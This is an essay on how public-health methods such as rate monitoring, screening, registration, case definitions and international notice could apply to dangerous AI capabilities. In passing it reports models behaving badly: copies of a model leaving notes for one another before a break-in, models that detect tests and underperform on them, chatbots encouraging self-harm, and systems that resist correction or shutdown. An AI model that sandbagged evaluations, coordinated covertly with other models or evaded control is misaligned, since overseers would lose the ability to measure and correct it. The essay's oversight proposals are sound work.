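*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) begins with monitoring questions that each have four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. For example, one question could be "Among companies that let an AI agent edit their customer records, how many lose data because of it per year?" A question in this form specifies what to count and what to divide the count by.

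They then estimate harm, $H$, and exposure, $E$, separately for two periods. The change in harm per use is

$$\frac{H_2/H_1}{E_2/E_1}$$

Suppose there were 100 incidents in 10 million sessions last year and 200 in 30 million this year. Incidents doubled while use tripled, so the rate fell by a third, from 10 per million sessions to about 6.7. A headline saying that incidents had doubled would be accurate, even though sessions had become safer on average.

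The two trends together give one of four trajectories:

| | Use is rising | Use is falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use is rising | Escalating: needs urgent attention | Concentrating: protect the people still affected |
| Harm per use is falling | Mitigating: safeguards may be working, so keep watching | Receding: continue as before |

If the data cannot support either trend, the label is "unclassifiable". The invented example is labeled "mitigating" even though the number of incidents doubled, so the label should appear with the total number of incidents.

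Mengesha and colleagues applied the method to conversations in which Americans sought a chatbot's support about suicide or self-harm. They estimated about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the rate of bad responses fell from 60% to 33% while the number rose by about two-thirds. These figures are rough because the researchers applied data that OpenAI published about its own products to every chatbot. Allowing for the uncertainty, they gave "mitigating" a 59% probability and "unclassifiable" 32%.

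The method works much less well for deliberate misuse. It could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not disclose how often they try and most failed attempts go unrecorded. Most of the dangerous capabilities that worry governments would cause harm through deliberate misuse.

### What a count of zero can show

A latent capability has not yet caused an incident, so a count of incidents starts at zero. Even so, if people have used a model in $N$ independent sessions without an attack, the true rate of attacks per session is probably below $3/N$, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 million sessions without an attack, that limit is one attack per 100 million sessions. At a billion sessions a year, the same limit would still allow ten attacks a year.

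Even this limit holds only if future users resemble past ones. One skilled attacker who finds a way around the filters could suddenly invalidate it. And if a capability could kill thousands of people on its first use, officials cannot wait for enough cases to calculate a trend.

Public health has other methods for hazards without symptoms. Screening for latent tuberculosis resembles a capability evaluation, since both look for a hazard before it does harm. Both also work best on groups where the hazard is more common. In the earlier example, 20% of the models had the capability, and most alarms from a test with 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity were correct. If only 1% of the models had it, about seven in eight alarms would be false. This is a good reason to concentrate thorough testing on frontier models and on others that give particular cause for suspicion, such as those with special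 training in virology.

Investigators trace a carrier after harm has occurred, to find the source before the next outbreak, as Soper did with Mary Mallon. Anthropic's search of its old test records was similar. Tracing can turn a minor incident into a warning about a larger one, but it can't help with a capability whose first use would be catastrophic.

An American laboratory must register before it may hold the Ebola virus, whether or not it has ever had an incident. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, point to a similar rule for industry, the European Union's Seveso III Directive, which bases a site's duties on how much of a dangerous substance it handles. Bank regulators also impose stricter rules on the largest and most connected banks before any of them gets into trouble.

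Registration is the closest parallel to what a government would want for latent capabilities, but it depends on holders knowing what they have. A factory can weigh its chlorine, but a developer has to run difficult tests to learn whether its model can attack a power grid. Requiring AI developers to register dangerous capabilities would therefore achieve little unless they also had to look for them.

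### The two regimes side by side

| | Public health | Dangerous AI capabilities, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Case definition | Shared national definitions, often with confirmed, probable and suspected cases | Each developer writes its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them |
| Duty to report | Doctors and laboratories report listed diseases; laboratories register listed pathogens | Mostly incidents; the EU also requires notice of very large models |
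| Independent laboratories | Routine for many diseases | Outside testers depend largely on the developer's consent |
| Exposure data | Population figures, surveys and contact tracing | Developers count sessions on hosted models but need not publish the totals |
| Power to restrict | Health departments can isolate people or bar them from certain work | The EU can restrict or recall a model; the US has used export controls |
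| Appeal | Courts can review a person's confinement | Providers can challenge EU fines; courts have little power to review US export controls |
| International notice | Governments must notify WHO within 24 hours of finding a possible international emergency | No general duty |

The lack of shared case definitions may be the easiest gap to close. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (2026) applies ideas from epidemic preparedness to medical AI but explicitly does not claim that AI failures behave like epidemics. It describes a case definition as the minimum standard of evidence that lets different hospitals compare incidents. The same idea could work for capabilities. A capability might be "suspected" when a model succeeds once at an agreed task, "probable" when the developer has repeated the result and ruled out mistakes, and "confirmed" when an outside team reproduces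 it.

In the invented case of the water plants, the capability would have counted as "suspected" after the first successful attack and "probable" by day 7, when the developer sent its report. If the law required a report at the "probable" stage, companies and regulators would have less to argue about than under a rule that depends on what a company "reasonably believed". They would find it harder to agree in biology, where nobody can safely carry out the full task. Anthropic already does something like this when it treats its models as possibly able to help make known biological weapons, but it chose both the evidence and the standard itself.

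Outside confirmation matters because a developer's own figures can be badly wrong. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* describes a model that many American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its reported accuracy was between 0.76 and 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and measured 0.63. At the chosen alarm level, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Independent tests guard against overstated results, which the developer of a medical product has a reason to report, and also against understated ones, which a company may have a reason to report when it approaches a capability threshold.

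Exposure is the one thing AI developers could easily measure better than health agencies. An epidemiologist often has to guess how many people met a carrier, but a developer that hosts its own model can count every session. California's rules on self-driving cars show how a government can use such figures. The rules let Abraham and colleagues check whether crashes had become more common per mile or cars had simply driven further. The crash rate per mile appeared to fall, but the drop was small enough that it could have been chance. An AI law could require developers to report the number of sessions with each yearly summary of incidents. No such figure exists for copies of an open-weight model that people run privately.

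Health departments have also learned to restrict a particular activity instead of confining a person, as they now do with typhoid carriers. Filters that block help with cyberattacks but leave the rest of a model available follow the same principle. The export controls of June 2026 were more like Mallon's confinement on an island, since Anthropic had to withdraw two models completely. Mallon waited more than two years for a judge to hear her case, and health law has since developed better protections. The EU has gone further than the United States in developing similar protections in AI law.

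### When to tell other countries

Gomez and colleagues have drafted criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They borrow from WHO's short list of diseases that governments must always report. Their framework would likewise escalate three kinds of AI incident immediately, before anyone has confirmed any harm:

- A model has given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
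- Someone has taken the weights of a model that could significantly help with misuse, and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained.
- A developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct a system or shut it down.

Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that there is little time to intervene in these cases and that no single organisation can see everything that might follow. For example, a developer may know that its weights have been stolen but not what the thief is doing with them.

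For other incidents, officials first ask whether AI played a part and whether the incident belongs with others that had the same cause and happened in the previous 30 to 90 days. They then assess whether the harm falls in the top two levels of a five-level scale, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it would leave permanent damage that affects other countries. A near miss that exposes a weakness in other developers' models leads to an alert, which shares information without calling for a full international response.

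These triggers are much better than California's rule on stolen weights, which applies only after a death or injury. They would still miss most latent capabilities, because the first trigger requires a model to have already given the help, and a test showing that it could do so would not meet it. In the water plant case, nobody has been harmed, nothing has been stolen and the developer is in control. At most, the framework might produce an alert at the last step.

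Governments could fix this by agreeing on a short list of capabilities that always require notice once an outside team has confirmed them, such as being able to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. For other capabilities, they could adapt a test from nuclear safety. Gomez and colleagues note that a country must report a nuclear accident if radiation could cross its border, even if the damage at home is minor. Similarly, a country would give notice if its companies' models could attack software that other countries also use.

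Nuclear comparisons are more common than medical ones in this area. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that they appear to dominate proposals about global catastrophic risks and international security. But a company can hide a capability inside its computers more easily than a country can hide a radiation leak from its neighbours, so an AI agreement would depend more on trust than a nuclear one.

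Governments may be reluctant to notify others of a new AI capability. South Africa suffered travel bans after it reported Omicron, and a country that reports a new capability would also be telling its rivals what to steal or build. A notice could avoid some of this harm by stating what type of software is at risk and how urgent the threat is, without identifying the model. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that the Chinese authorities now recognise AI incidents as a possible source of catastrophe comparable to epidemics, so other governments have at least some common ground with China.

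Preparation can begin before there is a treaty. Chatham House, a British policy institute, recommends having ready-made tools for particular kinds of crisis so that governments can act quickly without a comprehensive agreement. Mengesha (2026) proposes that the organisations involved exchange their plans in advance, including how they would decide how to respond to a given warning sign. This would take few resources and would reveal disagreements while there was still time to resolve them.

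### Where AI differs from disease

Disease takes time to spread from person to person. If each case infects two others after five days, an outbreak that starts with one person takes about 100 days to reach a million new cases in a single round of infection. Officials can use that time to trace contacts and slow the spread. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can start downloading an exact copy the same day. The Belfer Center at Harvard points out that public health agencies often recognise a threat only after it has begun to spread. They can sometimes recover from a late start, but recovery is much harder once copies of a model are widespread.

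Skills can also pass between models without anyone copying the weights. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) compares this to the way bacteria exchange small rings of DNA, sometimes across species, which spreads resistance to antibiotics. AI agents could pass on strategies through text, code or files, much as copies of OpenAI's model left notes for one another before the break-in at Hugging Face. The paper also suggests that developers could keep a stronger model in reserve to monitor those already in wide use, just as doctors keep certain antibiotics in reserve so that bacteria have little chance to adapt to them.

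*Interactive Alignment* acknowledges that AI agents can plan ahead, unlike bacteria. This difference also weakens the comparison with screening. Tuberculosis bacteria do not behave differently when a doctor tests for them, but models increasingly recognise tests, and some have performed worse on them than in other settings.

An AI company can also profit from a dangerous capability, because customers will pay for a model that finds software flaws. Mallon gained nothing from carrying typhoid and lost her livelihood when officials found out. The company therefore has a stronger reason than she did to dispute a positive result, and it has far better lawyers to help it do so. In this respect it resembles a chemical plant more than a patient, which is another argument for rules based on what an organisation holds. The public health case for compensating carriers is weaker for a company with billions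 in revenue, although a small developer might have a fair claim.

A model's danger also depends on who is using it, so testers cannot describe a capability fully without saying whom it would help. Public health has a similar problem, since the risk from latent tuberculosis is much higher for someone with HIV. Epidemiologists routinely consider the cause of a disease, the person exposed and the surroundings together, and AI testers could do the same by stating each result for a particular kind of user.

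Intent is harder to fit into the comparison, because an attacker looks for the weakest point in a country's defences and a germ does not. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* argues that the human body is a fixed target with evolved defences, and that medicine understands it increasingly well. AI could be used against computers, infrastructure, courts and political systems as well as bodies, and few of these are known to be robust. This is a strong argument against expecting a general defence like a vaccine. It is a weaker argument against borrowing public health's methods for finding and registering hazards, because a regulator can require a company to test for a capability without knowing every way someone might use it.

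Secrecy causes more practical trouble. Scientists in Botswana and South Africa helped the whole world when they published Omicron's genetic sequence, but a developer that published the full details of a dangerous capability would mostly help attackers and give away trade secrets. Outsiders will therefore never be able to check AI findings as openly as they check a new virus. However, the American programme that registers dangerous pathogens publishes yearly totals of inspections, losses and releases, and similar totals for AI would be of little use to attackers or competitors.

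### What is easier with AI

Monitoring frontier AI would involve far fewer organisations than monitoring pathogens. About five companies build frontier models, whereas the American pathogen programme oversees 230 organisations and carried out 196 inspections in 2024. If each of the five companies released six models a year, the same number of inspections would be enough to examine every model about six times. AI inspections would take longer and need rarer skills. The number of companies is not an obstacle now, but it could become one as more developers reach today's frontier.

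Tests on models are also easier to repeat. Mallon could provide only a limited number of samples. Testers can run the same version of a model a thousand times in a week, change one instruction at a time, and retrain a copy to see what it becomes capable of. They don't need a patient's consent, and they can save the exact version for another team to check years later. Repetition makes it less likely that a result is due to chance, but it does not correct a test that measures the wrong thing, so a second team with its own methods is still more valuable than another thousand runs.

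Treatment is also simpler, as long as the model runs only on computers its developer controls. The developer can then change the filters for every user in an afternoon, while a health department has to find and treat carriers one at a time.

### Lessons that carry over

The pathogen programme is the best template for a law on latent capabilities, and much of it would apply directly. Once tests showed that a model had probably crossed a threshold, the developer would register the capability, list everyone with access to an unrestricted version, and accept inspections. It would need permission before giving the weights to another organisation, as a laboratory does before it transfers a listed pathogen. A developer that wanted to publish the weights would need permission to supply everyone at once, which a regulator would rarely have grounds to give. Public health offers no more lenient approach,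 since no country lets laboratories send smallpox to anyone who asks.

New York released Mallon on conditions that nobody enforced, and she went back to cooking. A regulator that lets a developer release a restricted model should therefore set a date to check that the safeguards still work. The treatment of South Africa is a reason to protect companies and countries that report promptly, and to penalize only those that conceal what they know.

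Counting incidents remains useful for common, less severe harms such as fraud, where there are enough cases to show a trend and the damage from waiting is limited. Incident counts should not be the main source of warning about weapons.

A register of dangerous AI capabilities would miss any that no one had thought to test for, just as the forgotten smallpox vials in Maryland were on nobody's list. Health agencies use event-based surveillance, which collects reports of unusual events, to cover such gaps. An AI regulator could likewise collect reports of strange test results from outside researchers and company staff as well as from developers.
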